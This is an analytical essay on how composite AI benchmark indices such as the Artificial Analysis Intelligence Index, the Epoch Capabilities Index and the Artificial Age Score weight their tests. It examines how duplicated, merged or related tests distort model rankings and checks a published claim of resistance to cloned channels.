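The slope describes how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on its scale. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI therefore sharply separates models near its difficulty but barely distinguishes the others, which score close to 0% or 100%.

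Fitting a separate curve to each benchmark seems to help when many results are missing. Lin and Lin tested how well several methods predicted model rankings on benchmarks left out of the fit. Across 120 benchmarks, equally weighted S-shaped response curves reached an average rank correlation of 0.799, compared with 0.765 for averaged standard scores. A method that fits a straight line to each benchmark reached 0.815, not significantly different from the curves, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on the S shape.

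Response curves don't stop redundancy inflation either. The original method estimates capabilities by minimising the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, and a copied test adds the same gap to that sum again. If the maths, code and law tests all have the same curve, the best fit gives each model the capability at which the curve equals the model's average score (ignoring a small penalty that keeps the estimates from growing too large). Adding one copy of the maths test then puts A ahead of B, as it does in the plain average.

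Lin and Lin measured this on real data by duplicating existing benchmarks and all their scores. Under equally weighted response curves, 354 model configurations moved an average of 1.95 places. That is a small shift for a list that long, but their collection had 148 benchmarks, which reduces each copy's effect.

### Stated weights and effective weights

The weight that a designer writes down is the nominal weight. It often differs from the component's actual influence on the ranking, which depends on how widely the component's scores vary and how they correlate with the rest. One way to measure the influence is as a share of the composite's variance. If Y is the composite, component i has the share

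w_i × Cov(x_i, Y) / Var(Y)

where w_i is its weight share and Cov(x_i, Y) measures how far its scores and the composite vary together. The shares of all components add up to one.

In a weighted average of raw scores, a test's influence depends on how widely its scores vary as well as on its weight. If two uncorrelated tests have equal weights but standard deviations of 20 and 5 points, the first accounts for 400/(400 + 25), or 94%, of the composite's variance. A test on which nearly all models now score in the nineties can have half the weight and hardly affect the ranking of models.

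Standard scores remove differences in spread but not the effect of correlation between tests. Suppose three tests on a standard scale each have a weight of one third. Two of them correlate at 0.8, and the third correlates with neither. The correlated tests each account for 39% of the composite's variance and the third for 22%. An exact copy widens the gap between weight and influence. If three equally weighted tests are uncorrelated, adding a copy of one raises its share of the weight from a third to a half and its share of the variance from a third to two thirds.

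Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli studied this discrepancy in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013). They measured a component's importance by how much the composite's variance would fall, on average, if that component were held fixed. When the relationships are linear, this is the squared correlation between the component and the composite. For the three tests above, two of which correlate at 0.8, the values are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.22, so tests with equal weights differ threefold in importance. They examined six composites, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that stated and actual importance often differed widely. Adjusting the weights didn't always help, because the correlations often meant that no set of non-negative weights could produce the stated importance.

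The nominal weights set the rate at which points on one test offset points on another, as the OECD's handbook also points out. In the Artificial Analysis index, one point on FrontierCode makes up for three points on AutomationBench-AA, regardless of how the two correlate. A designer who wants that exchange rate has no reason to change the weights just because the variance shares look uneven. The shares also depend on which models are in the table, and general ability makes separate skills correlate. An unexpectedly large share is a good reason to check what a group of tests contains, but it doesn't prove that the tests repeat each other.

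Some designers let spread and correlation set the weights. Zhu and colleagues do this with a method called CRITIC in their index, which scores 158 benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement remains, and how widely capable models' developers report them. CRITIC first rescales the components and then gives each one a weight in proportion to

(standard deviation) × (sum of 1 − r over all the other components)

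where r is the correlation with each other component. Components that vary more and overlap less count for more. The resulting weights were 32.6%, 35.7% and 31.6%, so here the calculation made little difference from equal weighting.

CRITIC limits redundancy inflation, because a copy has r = 1 with the original and adds nothing to the original's sum. If one of three uncorrelated tests with equal spread is copied, the test and its copy together get 40% of the weight, compared with 50% under equal weighting. With a second copy, the three get 43%, and their share stays below half however many copies are added. The protection is only partial, however, and CRITIC can also give noise a high weight, because correlation alone can't distinguish noise from independent information. If three real tests correlate at 0.5 with each other and someone adds a column of random numbers with the same spread,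 each real test gets 22% of the weight and the random numbers get 33%.

### Averages, products and minimums

The designer must also decide how to combine the rescaled scores. An arithmetic mean lets a high score on one test fully offset a low score on another. The OECD's handbook gives the example of two countries, one with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with four scores of 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second. The harmonic mean, which divides n by the sum of their reciprocals, penalises low scores even more heavily, and the minimum counts only the lowest score.

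Here are the results for A and B under each rule, with A's score first.

| Rule | Three tests | One maths copy | Two maths copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 63.3 to 66.7 | 70.0 to 65.0 | 74.0 to 64.0 |
| Geometric mean | 60.8 to 66.5 | 67.1 to 64.8 | 71.1 to 63.8 |
| Harmonic mean | 58.7 to 66.3 | 64.3 to 64.6 | 68.2 to 63.6 |
| Minimum | 50 to 60 | 50 to 60 | 50 to 60 |

The harmonic mean keeps B ahead after one copy, but only because nobody copied the tests on which A scores low. The minimum doesn't change, since a second 90 or a second 60 can't alter the lowest score. This makes the minimum attractive as a defence against gaming.

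Near-duplicates, however, can lower the minimum. B's lowest score is its 60 in maths. Suppose somebody adds reworded maths tests on which B's scores vary randomly around 60 with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each new version gives B another chance of an unlucky result, so the lowest of four such scores averages 56.9 and the lowest of ten averages 55.4. A model whose weakest subject is law loses nothing unless its maths scores are nearly as low. Adding a test can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a composite built this way drifts downwards as the list grows. The tests also need to be of comparable difficulty, because if one is much harder than the others, the composite is just the score on that test.

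Wong and colleagues' main scoring method, Benefit of the Doubt, is also immune to exact copies. It gives each organisation whichever weights make its own score highest, provided that no organisation would score above 1 with those weights. A copy changes nothing, because any weight on it could have gone on the original instead. Noisy near-duplicates can only raise scores, since they give every organisation another measure on which it might do well. But the method often can't rank organisations. Model A, for example, would get all its weight on maths and model B all its weight on code, and both would score 1. In Wong and colleagues' data, 7 of 39 organisations got a perfect score, several of them with nearly all their weight on a single measure.

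### How a harmonic mean shaped a coding leaderboard

GSO and SWE-fficiency both test whether AI coding agents can make existing software run faster, and both compare the agent's solution with an official reference solution, but their scoring rules are very different. GSO, with 102 tasks, counts a task as a success if the agent's code is correct and at least as fast as the reference, and as a failure otherwise. SWE-fficiency, with 498 tasks, divides the agent's speed-up by the reference's speed-up, raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean of the ratios.

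Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, compared eight submissions that appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards. The two leaderboards rank 9 of the 28 pairs of submissions in opposite orders. The submission based on GPT-5 is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

They applied GSO's pass-or-fail rule to the SWE-fficiency results to see how much of the mismatch came from the scoring. The rank correlation between the leaderboards rose from 0.452 to 0.762, and the disagreements fell from 9 to 6. When they applied the harmonic mean to GSO's results, the correlation fell to 0.238 and the disagreements rose to 11. So the scoring rule explains part of the mismatch, and the difference in tasks explains some of the rest.

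The harmonic mean has such a strong effect because it gives failures so much weight. Each task adds 1/ratio to the denominator. A task on which the agent matches the reference adds 1, while a task at the floor of 0.001 adds 1,000, about twice what all 498 tasks would add if the agent matched the reference on every one. An agent that matched the reference on 496 tasks and hit the floor on the other two would score 498/(496 + 2,000), or about 0.20. That is lower than the 0.225 scored by the leader of the eight, which was based on Claude Opus 4.5.

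A failed solution counts as no speed-up, so the penalty for failing depends on how fast the reference is. The ratio is 0.5 if the reference is twice as fast as the original code, and 0.001 if it is a thousand times as fast. A few tasks with very fast references dominate the results. Chen and colleagues found that each submission's ten worst tasks make up between 58.5% and 82.8% of its denominator. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 makes up 33.6%.

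This is an extreme gap between nominal and effective weight, and it makes the score unusually sensitive to repetition. Entering that one task a second time would lower Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.225 to about 0.169. Under GSO's rule, one more copy among 498 tasks would move a score by at most a fifth of a percentage point. Copying a task under the harmonic mean mostly hurts the models that failed it, so someone gaming the score would copy the task a rival did worst on rather than the task their favoured model does best on.

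Chen and colleagues then raised the floor to 0.5, so no task could add more than 2 to the denominator. Six of the eight submissions changed rank. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first, and GPT-5 fell from second to fifth. The researchers don't recommend 0.5 as the correct value, and they accept that a benchmark may reasonably penalise severe failures. Someone who runs software where one slow function can halt everything may well prefer the original rule. But a reader who sees only the published ranking can't tell whether a submission is ahead on most tasks or only avoided two or three severe failures.

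### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis's widely used composite for language models is an arithmetic mean with fixed weights, so its only protection against overlap between tests is the choice of tests and their weights.

Most of the nine components are already percentages. AA-Briefcase, in which models carry out long office projects, produces an Elo rating instead, and Artificial Analysis converts it with

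(Elo − 500) / 2,000

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The range is fixed, and so is a model's rating once it has joined the index, so entering a weak model later can't change the scores of the others as model C did. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 5 points to the component and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points to the index. Artificial Analysis may still update the range as models improve.

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the fifth version of the index in October, with 60% of its weight on tests that have private questions or answers. Some of its design choices prevent double counting. HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, replaced the original exam, and the two components of AA-Omniscience share a single weight of 15%.

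The terminal tests are harder to judge. Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up 10% of the index, under coding, and Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15%, under science. In both, a model works through a command-line terminal and an automatic test suite decides whether it passed. A model that gained four points on both by handling the terminal better, without knowing any more science, would gain a full point on the index. That was Claude Opus 5.5's entire lead over GPT-6 Astra, 58 to 57, when the fifth version came out. The fixed weight of 25% per category can't limit this overlap because the two tests are in different categories, as with the maths test filed under law. The tests are not copies of each other, since Terminal-Bench-Science contains 70 scientific research tasks, and a designer may well want a quarter of the index to depend on terminal work. Only correlations adjusted for general ability, or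 a close reading of the tasks, could show how much the tests have in common.

The weight of a single question also varies widely between tests. The physics test CritPt has 40 questions and a weight of 10%, so each question is worth 0.25 index points. The accuracy component of AA-Omniscience has the same weight but 3,000 questions, so each is worth about 0.003 points. A CritPt question accidentally repeated in another component would therefore matter about 75 times as much as a repeated AA-Omniscience question.

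### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index has no hand-set weights. It began with Ho and colleagues' original fit, which covered 38 benchmarks and 179 models, and Epoch AI now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The results come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers. Epoch AI takes a model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as the amount of reasoning. It includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores fall between 10% and 90%. The final scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

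According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the index gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal. The least-squares version shows what this means. Each benchmark on its own implies some capability for a model, and the fitted capability is approximately a weighted average of these. A benchmark's weight in that average is proportional to

[α × p × (1 − p)]²

where p is the model's expected score. The expression in brackets is the steepness of the curve at that model's capability. With the slopes given earlier, a model near the difficulty of both benchmarks would have ARC-AGI count (0.21/0.08)², or about seven times, as much as WeirdML. For a model 20 points above ARC-AGI's difficulty, the expected score is 98.5% and the benchmark's weight falls to less than 1% of its peak. Effective weights therefore differ from model to model, and duplicates of an old, easy test do little harm at the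 top of the ranking.

Duplicating a test has a larger effect if the test still separates the top models. If a designer splits such a benchmark in two, both halves get about the same curve as the whole, and the sum of squared errors has two terms instead of one. This doubles the benchmark's weight, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Among 38 equally informative benchmarks, the split benchmark's share would rise from 2.6% to 5.1%. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the statistical model to individual questions, which would make such splits harmless. A question that appears in two benchmarks would still count twice unless someone removed the repeat first.

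Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model. It also estimates a noise level for each benchmark, so that erratic benchmarks count for less. The published formula treats each score as separate evidence, even when benchmarks are similar. Copying every benchmark once would therefore narrow the ranges by roughly 30% without adding any information. If only one benchmark were copied, the noise estimates could give the copy even more influence. The two identical sets of scores would pull the capability estimates towards them, so both would fit better, and the method might then estimate a lower noise level for both.

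Epoch AI's rules for including data remove some overlap. When a model has scores on both versions of a FrontierMath benchmark, only the newer one counts. The list still has separate entries for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and for the computer-use tests OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. Keeping both editions can be justified because a harder edition can separate strong models that the old one no longer can. The shared skill counts extra only for models in the middle range, which have informative scores on both.

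Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* can show which models would benefit from more tests of one kind. It keeps the curves from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its maths or software engineering results alone. An extra copy of a typical maths benchmark would raise the overall score of a model with 160 for maths and 155 overall, and lower the score of a model with the opposite pattern. It would probably lower the scores of Claude models. Ho and colleagues mention Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which the strongest pattern after general ability was good coding combined with poor vision and maths, a profile common among Claude models.

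## Removing exact duplicates and merging test families

Rescaling doesn't remove repeated tests, so a designer who wants them to count only once has to change the list of components or their weights. Designers usually group the tests that repeat each other, compute one score for the group, and give the group a weight. Grouping the tests takes most of the work, but the group's weight determines whether the ranking changes.

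### The weight of a merged test

In the example of models A and B, the list now includes a second copy of the maths test. The designer notices the copy and can deal with it in several ways.

| Treatment of the two maths entries | Maths share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both at full weight | 1/2 | 70 | 65 |
| Merge them and add up their weights | 1/2 | 70 | 65 |
| Merge them and keep the weight of one | 1/3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
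| Keep both at half weight | 1/3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |

Merging duplicate entries and adding their weights leaves one row each for maths, code and law, but A still leads. This mistake is easy to make because adding the weights seems careful. Keeping both entries at half weight restores B's lead. An auditor should therefore check the weights before and after a merge, because merging can shorten the list without removing the extra weight.

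The designer can keep any one of a set of exact copies. But two entries with the same name aren't copies if they come from different versions or settings. Lin and Lin dropped a score from their collection if its sources disagreed by more than 5 points out of 100.

Merging two tests that share only some questions also reduces the weight of the questions they don't share. Merging MMStar with MathVista, for example, would halve the weight of the MMStar items that don't come from MathVista. Dropping the shared items from MMStar's score would be more precise, but it requires results for individual questions, which many leaderboards don't publish.

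### Why averaging is better than deleting

When the tests in a group are not exact copies, a designer who deletes all but one must choose which to keep, and that choice can affect the ranking. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, BBH and MMLU-Pro rank models almost identically, yet removing MMLU-Pro changed the leader. When Sha and Zhao kept just three benchmarks, chosen for their independence from each other, only five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten. They conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects this ranking more than the choice of weights.

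Deleting a test also throws away its measurements. Suppose two separately written maths tests each measure a model's ability with a random error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the average of the two tests has an error of 3/√2, or about 2.1 points. Deleting one test leaves the error at 3. Averaging the two and counting the average as one test keeps the extra precision without giving maths more weight in the composite score.

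The simulation by Lin and Lin mentioned earlier shows how large the gain can be. Thirty populations of models took 80-item tests of eight capabilities, each with a weight of 1/8. When they added four fresh tests of one capability and kept its weight at 1/8, the mean squared error of the composite fell by 10.0%. Four exact copies left it unchanged. The size of the gain follows from the formula for the error variance of a weighted average,

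Σ w² × σ² / n

where the sum runs over the capabilities, w is a capability's weight, σ² is the error variance of one test, and n is the number of independent tests. If σ² is the same throughout, each capability contributes an eighth of the total. Going from one test to five removes 80% of that eighth, which is 10%. Even an unlimited number of tests of this one capability couldn't remove more than 12.5%.

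The same formula gives the result if the designer skips the last step and lets all twelve columns count equally.

| Four additions to one capability | Its share | Error variance, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, group weight fixed | 12.5% | 100% |
| Fresh tests, group weight fixed | 12.5% | 90% |
| Copies, every column equal | 41.7% | 178% |
| Fresh tests, every column equal | 41.7% | 67% |

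Giving copies full weight distorts the shares and magnifies the error of the copied test. Fresh tests with full weight give the least noisy composite of the four, but that composite measures a different mixture from the one the designer wanted.

The Artificial Analysis index already treats repeated runs this way. Models attempt each physics problem in CritPt five times, and Artificial Analysis averages the attempts within the test, so CritPt's weight stays at 10% of the index.

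### Complications with averages

Tests in a group may differ in difficulty, and models may have taken different ones. RULER, which tests how well models use long inputs, has six versions of increasing length. Lin and Lin give the published scores of one small model, Apertus-8B-Instruct, on the five shortest versions. The scores fall from 91.2% on the shortest to 61.4% on the fifth, and their average is 77.0%. If the developer had published scores for only the two shortest versions, the average would have been 89.2%. The designer should therefore average only the versions that every model has taken, or first put the versions on a common scale, for example with response curves.

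Averaging tests also narrows the spread of scores across models. If two tests are each scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.5, their average has a standard deviation of 0.87. The merged group then has slightly less influence on the composite than a single test with the same stated weight, unless the designer rescales the average.

Keeping every entry and splitting the weight avoids some of these problems, but missing scores then distort the weights. Suppose two maths tests have half weight each and a model has taken only one. Its maths weight is 0.5, compared with 1 each for code and law, so maths makes up 20% of its composite instead of a third. To prevent this, the designer has to divide the group's weight separately for each model, among the scores that model has.

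Lin and Lin divided each benchmark's weight among its available scores in a stricter version of the remeasurement test described earlier, with 824 added scores. This kept the share of the thirteen benchmarks nearly unchanged, at 33.7% compared with 33.8% before the additions. Equal weights per column would have raised it to 41.7%. All the new scores remained in the fit.

The corrected weights have to apply throughout the calculation. In another test, Lin and Lin added four copies of a benchmark and split the original weight among the five entries. Models still moved by 0.15 places on average, because the fitting procedure started from each model's average percentile, and that average gave every copy full weight. No model moved once the starting values also used the split weights.

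### Benchmark families

Exact copies are easier to handle than the other related benchmarks that Lin and Lin group into families, such as new editions, translations and extensions of older tests. Of their 148 benchmarks, 79 belong to 24 families with more than one listing, and the other 69 stand alone. If every benchmark gets equal weight, the 24 larger families hold 53% of the total. If every family gets equal weight instead, with each standalone benchmark counted as its own family, there are 93 shares and the larger families' portion falls to 26%.

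The second figure isn't obviously better. A family may contain one test at six lengths, or several sets of entirely different coding tasks that share a name and format. Lin and Lin kept the members as separate columns.

They also tried keeping one listing per family. For AIME, an American maths contest with a new edition each year, this moved models by an average of 10.8 places under equal weights. This shift reflects both AIME's smaller weight and the deleted scores. Models still moved by 8.7 places under a rule that already shared weight among similar benchmarks, which suggests much of the effect came from deleting scores.

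With a fixed family weight, a copied test doesn't reduce the weight of tests outside its family, but it still reduces the weight of the others inside it. Adding a copy of one test to a family of three raises that test's share of the family's weight from a third to a half. This probably partly explains why family weights did worse than split weights in Lin and Lin's copying experiment. Models moved by an average of 1.01 places with family weights, compared with 1.95 with equal weights and 0.15 when Lin and Lin split the weight among the known copies. Designers should therefore remove copies inside each family before weighting the families.

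### How a new category can raise a test's weight

Fixed category weights work like family weights, except that the designer groups the tests by subject. Adding a test to a subject's existing category doesn't increase that subject's share of the composite score. A developer whose system does well at maths therefore gains nothing by proposing a second maths test in the maths category, but gains a lot if the test is accepted as a new category.

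Suppose maths, code and law each have a third of the weight, and the designer accepts "quantitative reasoning" as a fourth equal category. If its only test is a copy of the maths test, maths makes up half of the composite, and A leads 70 to 65. In general, duplicating one of c equal categories raises its subject's share from 1/c to 2/(c + 1), so with four categories the share rises from 25% to 40%.

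Moving an existing test to another category can also change the composite. If four categories count for 25% each and the tests within a category are weighted equally, a test in a category of five counts for 5% of the composite. Moving it to a category with only one other test raises its weight to 12.5%. A model that leads its rival by 20 points on this test and ties on everything else would then lead by 2.5 points overall instead of 1, with the same test scores.

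Designers move tests between categories for ordinary reasons. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis renamed its Agents category Knowledge Work and moved GDP.pdf, which tests reading of long professional documents, into it from the General category. It also cut the test's weight from 10% to 5%. Because the index states a weight for every evaluation and category, readers can see how much the test counts before and after the move. If each category instead divided its weight automatically among its tests, a test's weight would depend on how many others were in its category.

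### Where a similarity threshold fails

If a designer merges non-identical tests whenever their similarity is above some threshold, a tiny difference in similarity can cause a large difference in weight. For example, A scored 88 and B scored 61 on the reworded maths test from earlier. Under a rule that merges tests correlating above 0.8, if the two maths tests correlate at 0.81, they become one average with a weight of a third, and B leads 66.8 to 63.0. If they correlate at 0.79, they stay separate and A leads 69.5 to 65.3.

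Correlations between benchmarks are rarely precise enough to show whether a pair meets a cutoff for merging. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* merged the two pairs that correlated above 0.8, but the 95% interval for each pair extends below 0.8, so either pair might have stayed separate with another sample of models.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer object to such jumps on principle, arguing that a small change to a test, such as a few extra items, should not cause a large change in its weight. A threshold also lets a manipulator work out exactly how far to reword a copy so that it counts as a separate test. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, discuss the same problem in social media, where generative AI can easily produce thousands of variations on one claim, from near-identical paraphrases to loosely related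 arguments. They conclude that no threshold can reliably separate duplicates from independent content.

Similarity also chains. If test x is close to y and y is close to z, a rule that links close pairs puts all three in one group, even if x and z are far apart. Berriaud and colleagues note that if each link is at most a distance r, x and z can be up to 2r apart. For correlations, the lowest possible value between x and z is

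r_xy × r_yz − √((1 − r_xy²)(1 − r_yz²))

If tests x and z each correlate at 0.8 with a test between them, they may correlate at only 0.28 with each other. In a chain of four tests where each correlates at 0.8 with the next, the first and last could even correlate at −0.35.

A chain can grow quickly, as the physical AI benchmarks show. In the audit, RealWorldQA has a correlation of 0.758 with ERQA and 0.748 with OmniSpatial, both below the 0.8 threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.72 would link both pairs and, through ERQA, add EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, forming a group of at least five benchmarks. However, most of ERQA's correlation with EmbSpatial and CV-Bench disappeared after the adjustment for general ability described earlier.

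Shared sources also link tests in chains. MultiPL-E translates the problems of two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, into other programming languages. Lin and Lin's definition therefore puts HumanEval and MBPP in one family, although neither comes from the other.

A manipulator can also exploit chaining, without copying the favoured test. B is strong in code and law. Suppose A's developer contributes a test about contracts written as software, similar enough to the code and law tests that the rule links all three. A scores 50 on it and B scores 70. The merged group and maths then each get half the weight, so A leads 70 to 65.

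A stricter rule, complete linkage, requires every pair of tests in a group to be similar. This prevents long chains, but if test y is similar to both x and z, and x and z are not similar to each other, y can join only one of them. If y joins x and each group gets equal weight, split evenly among its tests, x gets a quarter of the weight and z gets half. A slight change in the similarities could put y with z and reverse those shares. Lin and Lin applied complete linkage to the descriptions of their 148 benchmarks. The cut-off they used gave 104 groups, while another they considered would have given 141.

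They then added four copies of one benchmark at a time. With complete linkage, models moved by an average of 0.88 places when the copies had identical descriptions and 1.44 when the descriptions were paraphrased, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. Paraphrasing therefore removed about half of the protection. The largest move with paraphrases was 94 places, worse than the 73 under equal weights. Graded rules reduce the weight smoothly as similarity rises, which avoids a sudden change in weight at a cut-off.

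### When the repetition is intended

The main objection to merging is that a designer may include several tests of a subject because it matters more than others. In the case of pointing, the audit notes that a location in an image is close to the kind of input a robot's control system uses. Someone who builds robots might be happy for pointing to have two twelfths of the weight, and would see the merge as a mistake.

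The objection is right that equal shares per subject aren't inherently correct. Berriaud and Wattenhofer observe that tests, unlike voters, have no right to equal treatment. But that also applies to equal weight per test, so keeping repeated tests isn't neutral either.

A designer who wants maths to count for half can give maths, code and law weights of 2, 1 and 1. A then leads 70 to 65, as it does with the copied test, but explicit weights let readers see the preference and disagree with it, and they stay fixed when the list of tests changes. If maths instead counts for half because two of the four tests are maths tests, adding a second law test cuts its share to 40%, even though no one decided that maths matters less. Artificial Analysis stated such a preference in June 2026, when it raised the weight of its Agents category to 34% to emphasise agentic tasks, in which models carry out multi-step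 work with tools. It returned the weight to 25% in October.

Explicit weights don't settle which subjects deserve more, and developers can lobby over them. The choice of weights can also change which model ranks first. When Sha and Zhao drew random weights for the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the leader changed in 12% of draws with nearly equal weights and 63% of draws with very uneven ones. But with explicit weights, people are at least arguing about how much each subject matters. The designer can then choose the number of tests according to how precisely each subject needs to be measured, so a subject with a small weight may still need many tests if each one is noisy.

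## Checking a claim of built-in resistance: the Artificial Age Score

The Artificial Age Score's test for clones does not detect the extra weight that can remain after a merge. Seyma Yaman Kayadibi, a researcher at Victoria University in Melbourne, proposed the score to measure how much a language model's memory has deteriorated, and later described it as hard to game. Its formulas are short enough to check by hand.

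### How the score works

Kayadibi (2025), in *Redundancy-as-Masking*, calls the components "channels". A channel can be a single memory task, such as recalling the day of the week. The score adds up a penalty for each channel:

score = Σ w × (1 − R) × φ(x), where φ(x) = log₂((1 + ε) / (x + ε))

The recall quality x is above 0 and at most 1. The function φ turns it into a penalty, which is zero for perfect recall and grows faster as recall gets worse. A small constant, ε, keeps the penalty finite when recall is close to zero. With ε at 0.001, the penalty is 0.15 for a recall of 0.9, 1.00 for a recall of 0.5, and 9.97 for near-total failure.

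The channel has weight w and redundancy R, where R lies between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − R reduces the penalty for redundant channels. Lower scores are better, and a model with perfect recall scores 0.

### What Kayadibi claims

Two papers from late 2025 build rules around this formula. Both draw on the *Monadology*, in which the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz describes a world of simple units called monads. *Leibniz's Monadology as Foundation for the Artificial Age Score*, from November, gives proofs. *A Monad-Based Clause Architecture for Artificial Age Score (AAS)*, from December, turns the rules into short Python scripts.

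Splitting a channel should leave the score unchanged if the parts have the same recall and redundancy and their weights add up to the original weight. This claim is correct and fits the practice of splitting one weight between copies.

Empty or "ghost" channels should not affect the score either. Kayadibi's November rule gives a channel with no history either a weight of 0 or a redundancy of 1. A weight of 0 works, but a redundancy of 1 doesn't always, because the weights in that paper must add up to 1. If an empty channel takes half the weight, it adds no penalty of its own but halves the real channel's penalty.

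The score treats clones, meaning channels that behave identically, as one channel with their combined weight. In the December paper, Kayadibi concludes that nobody can game the metric by duplicating modules and that "adding clones does not hide underlying aging".

The November paper also claims that the framework penalises unsupported relabelling, and that dividing by the maximum penalty prevents artificial gains from "redundancy inflation". The phrase there means raising R artificially, not the extra influence of a repeated test. The division needs to be checked against both effects.

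### The clone test

The December script starts with one channel that has a weight of 1, a redundancy of 0.2 and a recall of 0.8, and applies three checks.

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| One channel, weight 1 | 0.2573 |
| The channel split into parts with weights 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2573 |
| The channel plus an empty channel with weight 0 | 0.2573 |
| Two clones, weight 1 each | 0.5145 |
| The two clones merged into one channel, weight 2 | 0.5145 |

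The script compares the last two rows, finds them equal and reports that clone deduplication works. But adding the clone has already doubled the penalty, and the merge keeps it doubled. To test whether the score resists clones, the script would have to compare 0.5145 with the original 0.2573.

Every weighted sum passes the script's test, because two equal terms always add up to one term with twice the weight. This includes the plain leaderboard average, even though adding a copy of a maths test changes the ranking it produces. Kayadibi also writes that removing redundant clones does not change the score, but deleting one of these two clones would halve the score.

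The claim that clones cannot hide ageing holds for this version of the score. The December script doesn't require the weights to add up to 1, and no channel's penalty can be negative, so adding a clone can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Comparisons between models can still be manipulated. Suppose the scores of models A and B in maths, code and law are recall values: 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 for A, and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 for B. A lower Artificial Age Score is better. With no redundancy, the results are as follows.

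| Channels | A, sum | B, sum | A, average | B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, code and law | 2.149 | 1.764 | 0.716 | 0.588 |
| Maths cloned once | 2.301 | 2.500 | 0.575 | 0.625 |
| Maths clones merged, weights added | 2.301 | 2.500 | 0.575 | 0.625 |
| Maths clones at half weight each | 2.149 | 1.764 | 0.716 | 0.588 |

Adding one clone puts A ahead, as it does in an ordinary average. The merge Kayadibi tested leaves A ahead, but splitting the original weight between the clones restores B's lead.

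When the weights must add up to 1, as they do in the other papers, clones can also hide a model's weakness. If the channel from the script is combined with a second channel that has perfect recall, and each has half the weight, the score is 0.129. Cloning the perfect channel once cuts the weak channel's weight to a third and the score to 0.086. With ten perfect channels, the score is 0.023, although the model's memory hasn't improved.

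Normalising the weights in the December script would not have revealed this. Its clone test has only one kind of channel, so two clones at half weight each would score 0.2573 again. The test would need a different channel for the clones to take weight from.

### What the redundancy factor measures

The factor 1 − R could correct for clones if adding a clone raised R. In the script, 1 − R is 0.8, and halving it to 0.4 for each of the two clones would bring their total back to 0.2573. But the script copies R = 0.2 to both clones, so the score counts them as if they had nothing in common.

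The definition of R in Kayadibi's original paper explains why it doesn't detect clones:

R = 1 − H / H_max

H is the entropy of a channel's answers, a measure of how varied they are, and H_max is the highest value it could have. R therefore measures how repetitive a channel's own answers are. If a test with varied answers is included twice, both copies have a low R and count almost in full. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an R of 1, so it gets no penalty for being wrong.

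Kayadibi recognises part of this problem, warns that a low score may show only "apparent youth" if high redundancy is masking poor recall, and recommends reporting R alongside the score.

*A Long-Run Persistence Theory for AI Systems* (August 2026), the most recent of the four papers, describes R as the extent to which a component's weakness overlaps with weaknesses elsewhere in the system, unlike the other papers. Here, 1 − R corrects for counting the same weakness twice. This is closer to what a score needs to handle clones, but the paper gives no way to calculate R from results.

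Taken literally, the new description also overcorrects for duplicates. Two exact clones overlap completely, so both would have an R of 1 and neither would count. Cloning a weak component would then remove its penalty. To count the weakness once, the score would have to split the penalty between the clones or keep one of them at full weight.

Whoever sets R can also use it to lower the score. Kayadibi proves that raising R, with everything else fixed, never raises the score. Another theorem in the August paper is that if the score approaches zero over time, recall must approach perfection in every channel that has weight. The proof must assume that R stays away from 1, because otherwise a system could reach zero through redundancy alone.

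### Dividing by the maximum penalty

The maximum penalty is the score that a model would get if its recall were close to zero in every channel. Kayadibi uses it in a measure called order:

order = 1 − Σ w(1 − R)φ(x) / Σ w(1 − R)φ(0)

If R changes so that 1 − R halves in every channel, the numerator and denominator both halve, so the order stays the same. The division therefore prevents gains from a uniform change in redundancy, but a manipulator would raise R only where recall is poor.

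Suppose two channels have equal weights and no redundancy, with recall of 0.8 in one and perfect recall in the other. The weak channel has half of the total effective weight, w(1 − R), and the penalty is 1.6% of the maximum. If somebody declares only the weak channel half redundant, its share of the effective weight falls to a third, and the penalty falls by a third to 1.1% of the maximum. Without the division by total effective weight, the penalty would have fallen by half, so the division reduces the gain but doesn't prevent it.

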